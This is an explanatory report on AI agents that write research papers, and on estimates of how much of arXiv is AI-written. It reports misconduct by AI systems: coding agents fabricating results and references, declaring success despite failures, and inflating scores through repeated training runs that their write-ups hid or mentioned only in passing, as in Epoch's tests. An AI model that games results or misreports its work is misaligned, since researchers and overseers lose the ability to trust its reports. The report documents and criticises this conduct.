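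Paper agents are also good at borrowing methods from other fields, since an LLM has been trained on far more of the literature than any specialist can read. The developers asked Denario to apply tensor trains, a compression technique from quantum physics, to the growth histories of dark matter halos, the clumps of invisible matter in which galaxies form. The technique was new to the subject, and few cosmologists would have known how to apply it. The resulting paper was accurate enough to be accepted at Agents4Science 2025, a conference where AI systems are the main authors and reviewers. But in the paper's own comparison, a few simple summary statistics predicted the properties of the simulated universe slightly better than the tensor trains did, so the technique was unnecessary, at least for these data.

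Denario can't do work outside the computer, such as collecting rock samples, recruiting patients or noticing that an instrument has come loose. Its developers also found its explanations shallow, and the Simons Foundation reports that some of the write-ups failed to convey how uncertain the results were. The developers recommend using Denario for quick tests of whether an idea deserves more attention, where these weaknesses matter less than in a paper that other scientists are supposed to rely on.

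Open-ended research is harder still, and a bigger budget does not necessarily help. Buntz (2026) reported in *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* that agents with $3,000 to spend failed in one test. Ha (2026), in *The Agentic Scientist*, argues that fully autonomous agents consider too narrow a range of ideas and then pursue small improvements without looking further ahead. His system is designed to correct this by running several research agents in parallel and checking their work against set criteria at every stage. A development version helped people write a paper that the artificial life conference ALIFE 2026 accepted.

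*ScientistTwo* (Pfister, 2026) describes a system of the same name that first measures how well the best existing methods perform and then tries to beat them. It also removes parts of its method one at a time to see which ones matter, and revises its work in response to simulated peer review. AI reviewers gave its papers higher average ratings than they gave papers by humans. In 2025, Denario did not use criticism to revise its work in this way. Adding that process takes more model calls and experiments per paper, so the better drafts may well cost more than $4, even as the price of running a given model falls.

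## How good are the papers that AI agents write?

Most papers by AI agents fall well short of what a leading conference would accept. They often score close to human papers when a reviewer reads only the text, but lower when the reviewer also checks the code and results. In autumn 2026, however, AI produced proofs of some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, so the average paper is a poor guide to the best that AI can do.

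### One workshop paper out of three

In the best-known test, Yamada and colleagues had The AI Scientist write papers for a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. Workshops are smaller than the main conference and have a lower bar for acceptance. This one, called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", covered deep learning ideas that had not worked. The organizers agreed to the experiment.

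The team submitted three manuscripts to the workshop, whose reviewers read 43 papers in all. The reviewers knew that some papers came from an AI system but not which ones. One of the three manuscripts received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45 percent, and the organizers said they would very likely have accepted it. The other two did not meet the standard for acceptance. The team withdrew the successful paper, as planned, because it did not want to set a precedent before scientists had agreed on standards for fully automated research.

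The workshop accepted 70 percent of its submissions. At that rate, three typical papers would have had a 97 percent chance of at least one acceptance, and on average about two would have been accepted. One or none would have been accepted about 22 percent of the time, so three papers are too few to show whether the AI papers were worse than typical ones. The test shows that The AI Scientist could write an acceptable workshop paper, which was news in 2025, but not how often.

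The AI Scientist also had human help. Nobody edited the manuscripts, but the team picked the most promising outputs at every stage and chose the three finalists partly by checking that the code ran and did what the idea required. Without this selection, the success rate would probably have been lower. The workshop's theme may also have helped, since the successful paper reported a negative result, and it's easier to find ideas that don't work.

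The team's researchers reviewed the three papers and concluded that one was good enough for a workshop and none for the main conference, which accepted 32 percent of its submissions that year. Several of the researchers work for or advise Sakana AI, the company that helped design the system, so they had little reason to be harsh. The faults they found included naive ideas, code that did not implement the main idea correctly, inaccurate citations, and duplicate figures.

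A smaller test, in which nobody selected among finished papers, had a similar outcome. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes six agents that tried to turn four research ideas into papers. Three ideas failed during implementation or evaluation, and the fourth became a paper at Agents4Science 2025. One recurring problem was that the agents declared success despite obvious failures.

To grade more papers than people could read, Yamada's team also built an automated reviewer. On papers from 2025, its balanced accuracy was 66 percent, the same as for human reviewers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that a reviewer would accept and the share of rejected papers that it would reject. The automated reviewer reached that score by being lenient, accepting 52 percent of the papers that the conference had rejected. Human reviewers accepted 17 percent of rejected papers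 in a 2021 experiment at another conference.

This reviewer's scores for The AI Scientist's papers rose steadily with each generation of LLMs, and also rose when the system ran more experiments per paper. The improvement across generations is probably real, but the reviewer lets through half of the rejected papers, so its approval doesn't show that an AI-written paper is sound.

### What happens when reviewers open the code

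*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test, with 117 papers. The researchers, from Cornell University, used ordinary coding agents instead of a specialized system: Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, and Kimi Code from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a setup called ResearchArena, each agent received a topic and short guidelines, then had to find an idea, run the experiments and write the paper alone. Each agent wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, from operating systems to computer vision, at an average cost of about $9 per paper.

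An AI system called the Stanford Agentic Reviewer first scored every manuscript from 0 to 10 without seeing anything else. The three coding agents then reviewed all 117 papers with access to the code, logs and results. Finally, two of the researchers together compared each paper's numbers and references with the files.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, text only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
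| Average score, with code and results | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers that do not match their own code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with false references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too few experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Papers whose experiments depart from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |
| Hours per paper | 13.0 | 6.8 | 4.1 |

Judging by the text, the Stanford AI reviewer rated the average Claude Code paper as good as the average human one. The human average was 5.42, based on 200 ICLR 2025 papers and weighted by the conference's acceptance rate. But this reviewer can barely tell good papers from bad. Human reviewers had rated the accepted papers 1.52 points above the rejected ones, while the AI reviewer rated them 0.25 points higher.

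The average also doesn't show how much the verdicts differed. The Stanford reviewer doesn't recommend whether to accept a paper, so Zhang and colleagues read all its reviews and classified them. They classified the reviews of 76 percent of the accepted human papers and 52 percent of the rejected ones as acceptances, which works out to about 60 percent of typical submissions. The share was 41 percent for Claude Code's papers and 5 percent for Kimi Code's.

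Every agent scored lower when its papers were judged with access to the code. Claude Code's score fell by 0.85 points, leaving it almost level with Codex, which had scored half a point lower on the paper alone. The researchers traced the weak papers to three problems: fabricated results, too few experiments, and experiments that departed from the plan.

A result counted as fabricated if the numbers in the paper did not match the output files, or if the paper described components or settings that the code did not have. Kimi Code sometimes invented results or reported comparisons with methods it had never run. Claude Code occasionally made up a result when an experiment had failed. The figures for false references are harder to interpret because they include both hallucinated references and real works cited with the wrong authors or other incorrect details.

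A paper had too few experiments if, for example, it relied on one small dataset, one model size, or a single run of a random process. Having too few experiments was Codex's main weakness, and is closely related to its honesty. Codex planned fewer than six experiments per paper, compared with 13 for Kimi Code, and often presented its work as a pilot study. A careful pilot on one small dataset is unlikely to mislead anyone, but few leading conferences would publish it.

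In the third group, the agent planned a comparison or test but left it out. Kimi Code did this most often, probably because it planned the most and spent the least time. All three agents also tended to compare their methods with old methods, even when their papers mentioned newer ones.

More money or better hardware would not have fixed much of this. When the researchers gave Codex far more powerful graphics processors for eight of the topics, its average score fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. They also scored 102 papers by FARS, a commercial system from Analemma that reportedly cost about $1,040 per paper. Judged on text alone, FARS averaged 5.06, while Claude Code scored higher at less than a hundredth of the price. Yamada's team found that more experiments led to higher scores, but the team's automated reviewer saw only the manuscripts.

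Zhang and colleagues judged none of the 117 papers good enough for a leading conference, though they did not submit any to one. Claude Code ran on Opus 4.6 and Codex on GPT-5.4, both several versions behind by December, so the exact percentages are out of date and newer models probably do better. The gap between the quality of the writing and the quality of the research is likely to last longer, because better writing can also make a weak experiment harder to notice.

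### 936 agents and two AI judges

The results of the experiment with 936 agents look better, at least at first. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall led it at alphaXiv, a website where readers discuss arXiv papers, and Markus Buehler of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was among the senior authors. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, that the paper, *A Society of AI Scientists*, has 43 authors and appeared on alphaXiv on November 19, 2026. The group released the manuscripts, code, data, reviews and chat logs, so outsiders can check its claims.

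It grew from one laboratory to five and then to 35. People chose the topics and paid for the computing but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models.

The group compared 202 of the agents' studies with 202 human preprints on similar subjects from the same months, with the authors' names removed. On a 10-point scale, the agents' studies scored 2.01 points higher for rigor, 2.08 higher for keeping claims in line with the evidence, and 1.27 higher for the detail a reader needs to repeat the work. The human preprints scored 0.39 higher for novelty and 0.30 higher for significance.

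The raters were two Gemini models that read only the text, and the same experiment gave good reasons to distrust such raters. Maier reports that the researchers tested 21 text-only AI judges by scrambling the words of a text, and all 21 failed. The agents had also founded their own journal, whose reviewers flagged exaggerated claims in about three-quarters of the submissions. This is hard to reconcile with the high score for keeping claims in line with the evidence, unless human authors exaggerate even more or the Gemini models rewarded cautious wording even where the reasoning wasn't cautious.

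The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories scored slightly below the human preprints, but the difference was not statistically significant. A good procedure seems to have mattered more than the number of agents.

The agents' journal produced 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than 4 cents each. In one test, its text-only reviewers could not tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which openly disclosed the limitation.

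When the reviewing system ran out of credit, the agent that served as editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes it found a serious problem in each. In one, a program meant to verify answers was looking them up in the answer key. In another, a prompt already contained the functions that the model had to find. In the third, a script replaced wrong attempts with the right answer. Another agent then checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, the paper's reported accuracy dropped from 91.7 percent to 64.6 percent, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

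A guest editor later turned 276 of the reviewers' criticisms into programs and ran them on the papers' data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. Major criticisms from text-only reviewers therefore overturned the main conclusion about half the time, which is often enough to justify checking them but not to reject a paper without a check.

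The agents were worst at interpreting their results. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68 percent presented this as proof that there was no effect. A small experiment can easily miss a real effect, so the conclusion does not follow. In one case, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service and interpreted them as a "collapse" of self-improvement in AI models.

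Novelty was the other weak point, and the gap looks much wider on measures other than the Gemini ratings. The largest group of studies was about continual learning, or training a model on new tasks without making it forget old ones. The researchers compared 125 of these studies with 166 human papers on the subject from major conferences. A new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem appeared in 90 percent of the human papers and 20 percent of the agents' studies. The proposed solution beat the strongest existing one in 76 percent of the human papers and 11 percent of the agents' studies.

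This comparison is unfair to the agents, because conference reviewers had already removed the weaker human papers and nobody had filtered the agents' work. This filtering probably explains part of the gap, but hardly all of it. In most of their studies, the agents did no more than diagnose a problem in a setting they had built themselves.

Agents may also struggle to tell what is new. Torres reports that René Bekkers, of Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, tested 15 AI literature search tools on 48 known replication studies about charitable giving. The best tool found about a third of them, and all 15 together found half. Perplexity, which Denario uses to find references, found fewer than ten.

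### Current models at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has tested newer models on the work its own staff does. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round, from October, in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models each attempted 11 tasks, including short research reports, research plans, charts and studies of data centers. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee. It got one attempt per task and no human help.

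Epoch graded the models' work by the standards it applies to its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average. They caution that the models did not necessarily do 65 percent of the job, since the criteria they met may have been the easy ones. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every task if a person had submitted the same work. The models did well on coding and data analysis but badly on designing experiments and interpreting the results.

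In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' answers so low that 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The agents that reported a "collapse" based on error messages made the same kind of mistake. A reviewer with only the text would have trouble noticing either mistake, because a finding from a faulty setup reads like a real one.

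Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

Epoch's standard is higher than arXiv's, so a model can fail as an Epoch employee and still write a paper that an arXiv moderator would let through.

In a third test, Epoch examined whether AI can make a discovery in AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to invent a better way of training LLMs. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. The benchmark was a human-written 2026 paper about a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper.

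Fable 5's method brought no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training so much that the fair figure was at most 15 percent. This improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods.

Both write-ups made the work look better than it was. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their transcripts show they recognized that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described the purpose of its repeat runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention them at all. Owen and Bye could not tell how deliberate this was, though it makes little difference to a reader, who sees the same inflated score either way.

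Newer models had probably seen the human paper during training, and GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of the paper's method from memory without mentioning the source. It scored higher than any other model but still fell short of the original. So besides lacking ideas, the agents had trouble carrying out an idea that someone else had already tested.

### Proofs of famous open problems

The best AI-produced work of autumn 2026 is of a much higher standard. Torres covers a machine-checked proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a central conjecture about prime numbers. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof that solves a major problem in Yang-Mills theory, the mathematics behind the forces inside atomic nuclei. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song presented a fast algorithm for finding the minimum spanning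 tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the points of a network, which solved a problem that had been open for decades. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI".

Much of the difference between these results and the typical agent's paper is in how they are checked. The two proofs are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. If an agent fails a thousand times and succeeds once, Lean rejects the failures without anyone having to read them. Denario's drafts have no such automatic check, so people have to read them all.

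Automatic checking works even when people can't follow the argument. Nobody yet understands the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge released only in Lean. Other mathematicians have started a joint project to extract a readable version. For Yang-Mills, physicists appointed by OpenAI confirmed the Lean version while the 1,147-page written proof was still unpublished.

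People still have to make sure that the computer has checked the right statement. OpenAI's November paper on matrix multiplication gives the exact rate at which the work grows with the size of the matrices. Its theorem covers methods that use division, but Torres notes that the Lean version covers only methods without it, and someone had to read both versions to notice the gap. It is probably harmless, since Volker Strassen showed in the 1970s that division does not help much with problems of this kind.

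Experiments in machine learning also produce a number that a computer can check, but this is much weaker evidence than a proof. The number varies by chance, so an agent can raise it by trying again, as both models did in Epoch's test. Repeated attempts at a proof do no harm because a wrong proof cannot pass by chance.

The contrast looks larger than it is because the public hears much more about the problems AI solved than about those it failed to solve, whereas ResearchArena counted every paper its agents wrote. Nobody can calculate AI's success rate on famous conjectures from its successes alone, and that rate could well be lower than Denario's one in ten.

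Effort and expert direction also matter, and both vary a lot. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford University, used GPT-6 Astra to develop several of the calculations in a November preprint on quantum gravity. The work took many months and roughly 400 million tokens, the small pieces of text that LLMs process. At a guessed price of $2 per million tokens, that would cost $800, or 200 times as much as a Denario paper, not counting Chandrasekaran's time. No specialist had commented publicly on the result by the end of November, so it is too early to know how good it is.

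Khanna, Putterman and Song described their intellectual contribution to the main ideas as minimal. But they verified, simplified and explained the algorithm, and they knew the field well enough to recognize that it answered an old question. An agent that picks its own topic in machine learning gets none of this help, and the example of FARS suggests that money alone does not replace it.

The experiment in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) falls somewhere between the famous proofs and the $4 draft. The two Purdue University researchers gave groups of ordinary coding agents a short description of a field, access to the literature, and an instruction to make correct and useful progress without stopping, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents had written formal proofs, notes and paper-length drafts in five areas of physical science and optimization theory.

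Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest that agents can now handle much of the routine work in theoretical research, at least in the fields they tried. They may be right, but they had not yet reviewed most of the output when they wrote this, and they expect a full review to take months. Software can confirm the formal proofs in the meantime, but it cannot determine which theorems are new or whether anyone in the field would want to use them.

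## How much of what is on arXiv was written with AI?

AI probably wrote or heavily edited the text of a third to a half of new arXiv papers in 2026. Many others had lighter help, such as a grammar check. The figure depends greatly on the field and on what researchers count as AI use. For astronomy alone, recent estimates range from 11 to 87 percent.

### Detectors, telltale words and disclosures

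Researchers can run papers through a trained detector, count words that LLMs overuse, or look for statements in which authors disclose their use of AI.

A trained detector is a machine learning model that scores how closely a text resembles LLM output. According to Pangram, which sells a detector, earlier detectors instead compared each word of a text with the words an LLM would be likely to choose next, and were more likely to flag a text the more often it matched those predictions. People also make predictable word choices, especially in the stock phrases of scientific papers, so these detectors could flag human writing. Pangram calls these earlier attempts "abject and public failures", though it is describing its competitors.

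According to *How does Pangram actually detect AI?*, the company trains its detector by starting with about a million documents written by people and having LLMs write an equivalent of each one. The detector learns to tell the two versions apart. Since both cover the same subject, recognizing the topic doesn't help it much.

Counting words can show roughly what share of a field's papers were written with an LLM, but not whether a particular paper was. LLMs use words such as "delve", "pivotal" and "underscore" more often than human writers do. If these words appear 10 times per 100,000 words in ordinary papers and 30 times in papers written with an LLM, an average of 20 across this year's papers would mean that about half had an LLM's help. The average is easy to measure, but the other two rates are not. Liang et al. (2025) estimated them by counting words in papers from before ChatGPT and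 in text that an LLM had modified.

Ginsparg has been testing other signs of AI writing for arXiv. Data & Society, a research organization, lists text density, patterns in common words such as "the", slide-like bullet points, and traces of machine translation that can expose pasted paragraphs.

Disclosures can reveal AI help that leaves no trace in the wording. In *On AI Disclosures*, an essay that calls for mandatory disclosure in mathematics, Kretschmer (2026) states that he used GPT-5.6 Sol to find and check facts, recall words and help with the bibliography, but wrote all the text himself. A detector of AI-written text should find nothing in that essay. However, authors can choose not to disclose, so a count of disclosures is normally a minimum for how many papers used AI.

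| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained detector | Papers whose text closely resembles LLM output | Help with ideas, code or proofs, and text that someone has reworded |
| Word counts | Even light AI editing, across a whole field | Which papers had help, and words that authors have learned to avoid |
| Disclosures | Any kind of help that authors report | Authors who keep quiet |

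### The study of 12,750 papers

The most detailed comparison of fields comes from unslop (2026), a website with a free AI detector. Its developer collected 12,750 papers, about 25 per month from each of ten fields, covering January 2023 to July 2026 and eight months in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

The developer scored the first version of each paper, so a revision from 2026 could not make a 2023 paper look AI-written. The scores cover the full text because abstracts can be misleading. One paper scored under 20 percent on its abstract and over 70 percent on its body.

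The developer set the detector's threshold so that it would flag 0.4 percent of the papers from before ChatGPT, or eight out of 2,000. At the same threshold, the flagged share began to rise within months of ChatGPT's release and reached about 32 percent in the latest complete quarter.

It had been higher in January 2026, at about 39 percent, according to the developer, who is known on the discussion site Hacker News as dopamine_daddy (2026). But each month's figure is based on only about 250 papers and has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so the decline since then may be partly chance.

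The table shows the flagged share in each field over the 12 months to July 2026. The figures from before ChatGPT are averages across three sensitivity settings, so several are above 0.4 percent.

| Field | 12 months to July 2026 | 95% interval (rounded) | Before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 65.0% | 59–70% | 0.2% |
| Quantitative biology | 56.3% | 51–62% | 3.5% |
| Electrical engineering and systems | 51.3% | 46–57% | 1.7% |
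| Economics and finance | 47.0% | 41–53% | 2.5% |
| Applied physics | 34.0% | 29–40% | 1.3% |
| Statistics | 31.3% | 26–37% | 1.8% |
| Condensed matter physics | 24.0% | 19–29% | 0.0% |
| High-energy physics | 14.0% | 10–18% | 0.5% |
| Astrophysics | 10.7% | 7–14% | 0.0% |
| Mathematics | 0.7% | 0–2% | 0.0% |

The overall figure of 32 percent seems to give each field equal weight, since the plain average of the ten shares is 33 percent. But computer science supplied close to half of arXiv's papers in 2025, and its flagged share of 65 percent would alone account for almost a third of all papers. Weighting the fields by size, with some guesses for the smaller ones, gives an overall flagged share of about 40 percent.

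In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) compared review papers, which summarize earlier research, with other arXiv papers. AI-generated text was more common among the reviews, but there were almost six times as many AI-generated papers among the others, because arXiv has far more non-review papers.

One Hacker News reader asked whether the detector had been trained on the older papers. If it had memorized them, it might label them human-written and flag newer ones just because they were unfamiliar. The developer replied that they had tried their best to prevent this. *The rising tide pt1* (2026) examined whether Pangram had the same problem, using quantum physics abstracts. Memorization should make the flagged share jump where the training data end, but the share rose gradually, starting around July 2024. That result applies only to Pangram, although unslop's flagged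 share also climbed over several years.

In *How do we know if writing is AI?*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) used Pangram to check economics papers. He found at least one AI-written passage of 300 words in almost half of the arXiv papers and in roughly a quarter of the National Bureau of Economic Research's working papers. The arXiv figure is close to unslop's 47 percent, but this may be a coincidence, because he counts a long paper with a single AI-written passage, while unslop scores the text as a whole.

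### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

A detector flags some human papers and misses some AI-written ones. Anyone who knows both error rates can correct for them:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

unslop reports a detection rate of 85 percent, which is the share of AI-written texts that its detector catches. With 32 percent of papers flagged and a false positive rate of 0.4 percent, the true share is (32 − 0.4) / (85 − 0.4), or about 37 percent. In a sample of 1,000 papers, about 374 would be AI-written, and the detector would catch 318 of them. It would also wrongly flag two or three of the 626 human-written papers, for a total of about 320 flagged papers.

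| Detection rate | True share |
|---|---|
| 90% | 35% |
| 85% | 37% |
| 70% | 45% |
| 50% | 64% |

The estimate depends much more on missed AI papers than on false positives. Another Hacker News reader objected that papers from before ChatGPT are a poor comparison because language changes over time, and that people will eventually pick up phrases from the AI text they read. But even if such changes had raised the false-positive rate from 0.4 to 5 percent, the estimate would fall only from 37 to 34 percent.

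The detection rate is harder to estimate because the detector detects text from some LLMs better than others, and unslop can't test it on the exact mix of models and prompts that authors use. If authors' text is harder to detect than the test material, the true share is above 37 percent. The same correction raises the size-weighted figure from 40 percent to about 47 percent.

### Why estimates for astronomy range from 11 to 87 percent

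Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, counted 38 telltale words in 207,111 astronomy papers from 2015 to mid-2026. They used papers from before 2020 as a baseline for ordinary writing and 392 papers that disclosed LLM use as a baseline for LLM-assisted writing. They estimate that 20 percent of papers were written with LLM assistance in 2024, 54 percent in 2025, and 87 percent in the first half of 2026.

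unslop flagged only 10.7 percent of astrophysics papers. The two figures can both be right because they measure different things. Saad and Ting count a paper even if an LLM only corrected the grammar of one section, while unslop looks for text that reads as machine-written overall. To match their estimates, unslop's detector would have to catch between 12 and 20 percent of the papers that they count. That is plausible for lightly edited text, but nobody seems to have checked by running both methods on the same papers.

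Estimates based on word counts depend on an assumption about how astronomers would write today if LLMs didn't exist, which nobody can observe. Telltale words were already becoming slightly more common before 2020, and Saad and Ting's main estimate assumes that this trend continued. Assuming instead that it stopped in 2020 raises their figure for 2025 from 54 to 80 percent. Other changes to their assumptions lower it to as little as 36 percent.

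In *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?*, the journal editor behind the blog telescoper (2026) objects that language was changing long before LLMs and suggests comparing 2006–2010 with 2011–2015. Saad and Ting's main estimate already allows for steady change, but this comparison would show whether vocabulary sometimes shifts faster on its own. The editor also notes that Claude helped Saad and Ting with their analysis and writing.

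Some researchers use a cruder method that checks only whether a telltale word appears in a paper at all, which can greatly overestimate AI use. The typical astronomy paper grew from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025, so almost any word is now more likely to appear at least once. When Saad and Ting applied this method to neutral words such as "galaxy" and "redshift", it implied that 51 percent of papers had AI help. They avoid most of the problem by counting how often words appear relative to the length of the text.

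Authors also learn which words to avoid. Use of "delve" has declined since mid-2024, after it became known as a sign of AI writing, while use of "underscore" has continued to rise. In 2023, telltale words were 3.5 times as common in papers written with AI help as in those written without it, but by 2026 the ratio had fallen to 1.5.

Saad and Ting adjust for this by tracking papers whose authors disclosed using LLMs, but those authors may not be typical LLM users. If they use telltale words twice as often as other LLM users, the 2025 estimate should be 22 points higher. If they use them half as often, it should be 4 points lower.

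Only 0.81 percent of astronomy papers disclosed the use of AI in 2025. That is about one disclosure for every 66 papers that Saad and Ting estimate had an LLM's help. Nearly all of these disclosures mention grammar, clarity or language editing. In telescoper's experience, authors who disclose AI use understate it.

Journal rules don't seem to solve this. In *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge*, He and Bu (2025) analyzed more than 5.2 million papers from 5,114 journals. Most journals require disclosure, but He and Bu found a big gap between how many researchers use AI and how many admit it, according to Physics World's *Scientists are failing to disclose their use of AI despite journal mandates* (2026). Biologists seem more forthcoming than astronomers. In *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Abrishami found that 17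 percent of biology preprints acknowledge using an LLM.

### Why the mathematics figures differ so much

unslop flagged almost no mathematics papers, yet a growing share of mathematicians report using AI. Abrishami, in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, found that the share had been only 4 percent in April. In November, Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions.

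In *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026), Hendrik De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, examined all 152 papers that appeared in two arXiv categories between September 14 and 18. Of these, 53 reported using AI for the mathematics, eight reported using it only for language, typesetting or figures, and six reported not using it at all. The other 85 had no statement about AI use.

| Period | Measure | Share of mathematics papers |
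|---|---|---|
| 12 months to July 2026 | Flagged by unslop's detector | 0.7% |
| April 2026 | Acknowledge AI use | 4% |
| August 2026 | Acknowledge AI use | 25% |
| September 14–18, 2026 (two categories) | Disclose AI use of any kind | 40% |
| Late November 2026 | Disclose AI contributions | about 50% |

The difference is partly due to timing, since unslop's figures stop in July and most of the rise in disclosures came later. AI was also getting much better at mathematics. Norms were changing too, and in June Scientific American reported on the Leiden Declaration, in which mathematicians called on colleagues to disclose their use of AI. Some of the increase in disclosures may come from authors who were already using AI and have started to say so.

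The two methods also measure different things. A detector can't identify AI use by a mathematician who gets the key step of a proof from an LLM and then writes the paper unaided. One author told De Bie that AI had found a connection they had never noticed between their PhD thesis and another of their papers.

unslop's detector may also have a blind spot. It ignores equations and references, and the sentences that remain in a mathematics paper look little like the scientific English it learned from. Its developer concedes that a low score in mathematics is only weak evidence of human writing. If an LLM had written a third of the papers, the detector would have to miss about 98 percent of them to arrive at 0.7 percent.

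Word counts suggest that unslop misses some AI writing in mathematics. Briefly's *How scientists caught AI writing their colleagues' papers* summarizes a study of more than a million papers that attributed 7.8 percent of sentences in mathematics to AI, compared with 22.5 percent in computer science. The mathematics rate is about a third of the computer science rate in that study, but about a ninetieth by unslop's count.

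If every statement was honest, authors used AI for the mathematics in 35 to 91 percent of the papers De Bie examined, depending on how many of those who made no statement also used it. De Bie thinks the true share is probably above 35 percent. For each of the 152 papers, he emailed the authors to ask for a statement, and he received 33 replies. Several authors promised to add one when they revised their paper, and some refused to name the model they had used.

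Disclosing AI use doesn't mean that AI did most of the work. In August, only 6 percent of mathematics preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution, which was about a quarter of those that mentioned AI.

### Rewriting tools and non-native English writers

Authors who want to hide AI writing can reword it with another program. A Hacker News reader generated a text with Claude Opus 4.8, had Grammarly make it sound more human, and found that Pangram repeatedly classified it as entirely human. The result from GPTZero, a competing detector, suggested that a person had written it and AI had polished it. This is one anecdote, and detectors vary in how well they handle rewording. But if a quarter of AI-written papers escaped detection this way, unslop's detection rate would drop from 85 to 64 percent, and the true share would be about 50 percent instead of 37.

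People who write in a second language risk being wrongly flagged, because some use plain, conventional phrases that a detector may mistake for an LLM's. unslop's older papers surely include many by such authors, but the study doesn't report their false-positive rate separately. If they made up a fifth of all authors and received all the false alarms, their rate would be 2 percent, compared with 0.4 percent overall.

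If 25,000 of the papers in a month are human-written, a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.4 percent would wrongly flag 100 of them. That would hardly affect an estimate for all of arXiv, but it matters a great deal to the people who wrote those papers. The developer of unslop warns that a score is never grounds to accuse a particular person.

### Polished studies and agents' papers

A detector may give the same high score to a paper that an LLM reworded and a paper that an AI agent drafted. For example, an astronomer might spend two years analyzing telescope data, write up the results in imperfect English, and ask an LLM to rewrite every paragraph. Someone else might upload a dataset to Denario and have a draft half an hour later. If the Denario user then rewrites the draft by hand, it may even look more human to the detector than the astronomer's paper.

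In *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, Gray (2025) notes that readers and reviewers also struggle to tell whether an LLM wrote most of a text or only revised or translated a person's work.

In *GPT Editors, Not Authors*, DeHaan, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for breaks in style within arXiv papers to distinguish AI editing from AI authorship. A sudden change in style may indicate a passage that an LLM wrote. But if a paper has no such breaks, an LLM could have edited all of it or written all of it.

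Detailed disclosures could separate the two cases. De Bie wants authors to state which models they used, which sections or theorems involved AI, and whether it explored ideas, proved results or checked them. People who pass off an agent's paper as their own have the least reason to provide these details.

The estimates therefore don't measure how many papers came from agents, or how many would exist without AI. unslop's developer guessed that most of the flagged papers report real findings in AI-written prose. Another Hacker News reader replied that the ones he had looked at were "clear slop". unslop's scores are compatible with either view.

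## Did AI cause the surge in submissions?

AI probably caused much of the unusual growth in 2026, especially in mathematics, but the evidence is circumstantial. There is little sign that paper agents working on their own wrote a large share of the new papers.

Some people who blame AI for the surge may mean only that AI use and submissions rose at the same time, which is true. Others may mean that AI lets researchers write more papers than they otherwise would, or that agents now produce much of what arXiv receives, as the reports about $4 papers suggested.

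### Two accelerations

Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, tried to date the surge without an AI detector. He fitted a steady growth rate to arXiv's monthly totals since 2010, adjusting for the season, the number of weekdays in each month and the pandemic. He then searched for the dates when changing the growth rate would most improve the fit. He found one change in mid-2022 and another between December 2025 and February 2026.

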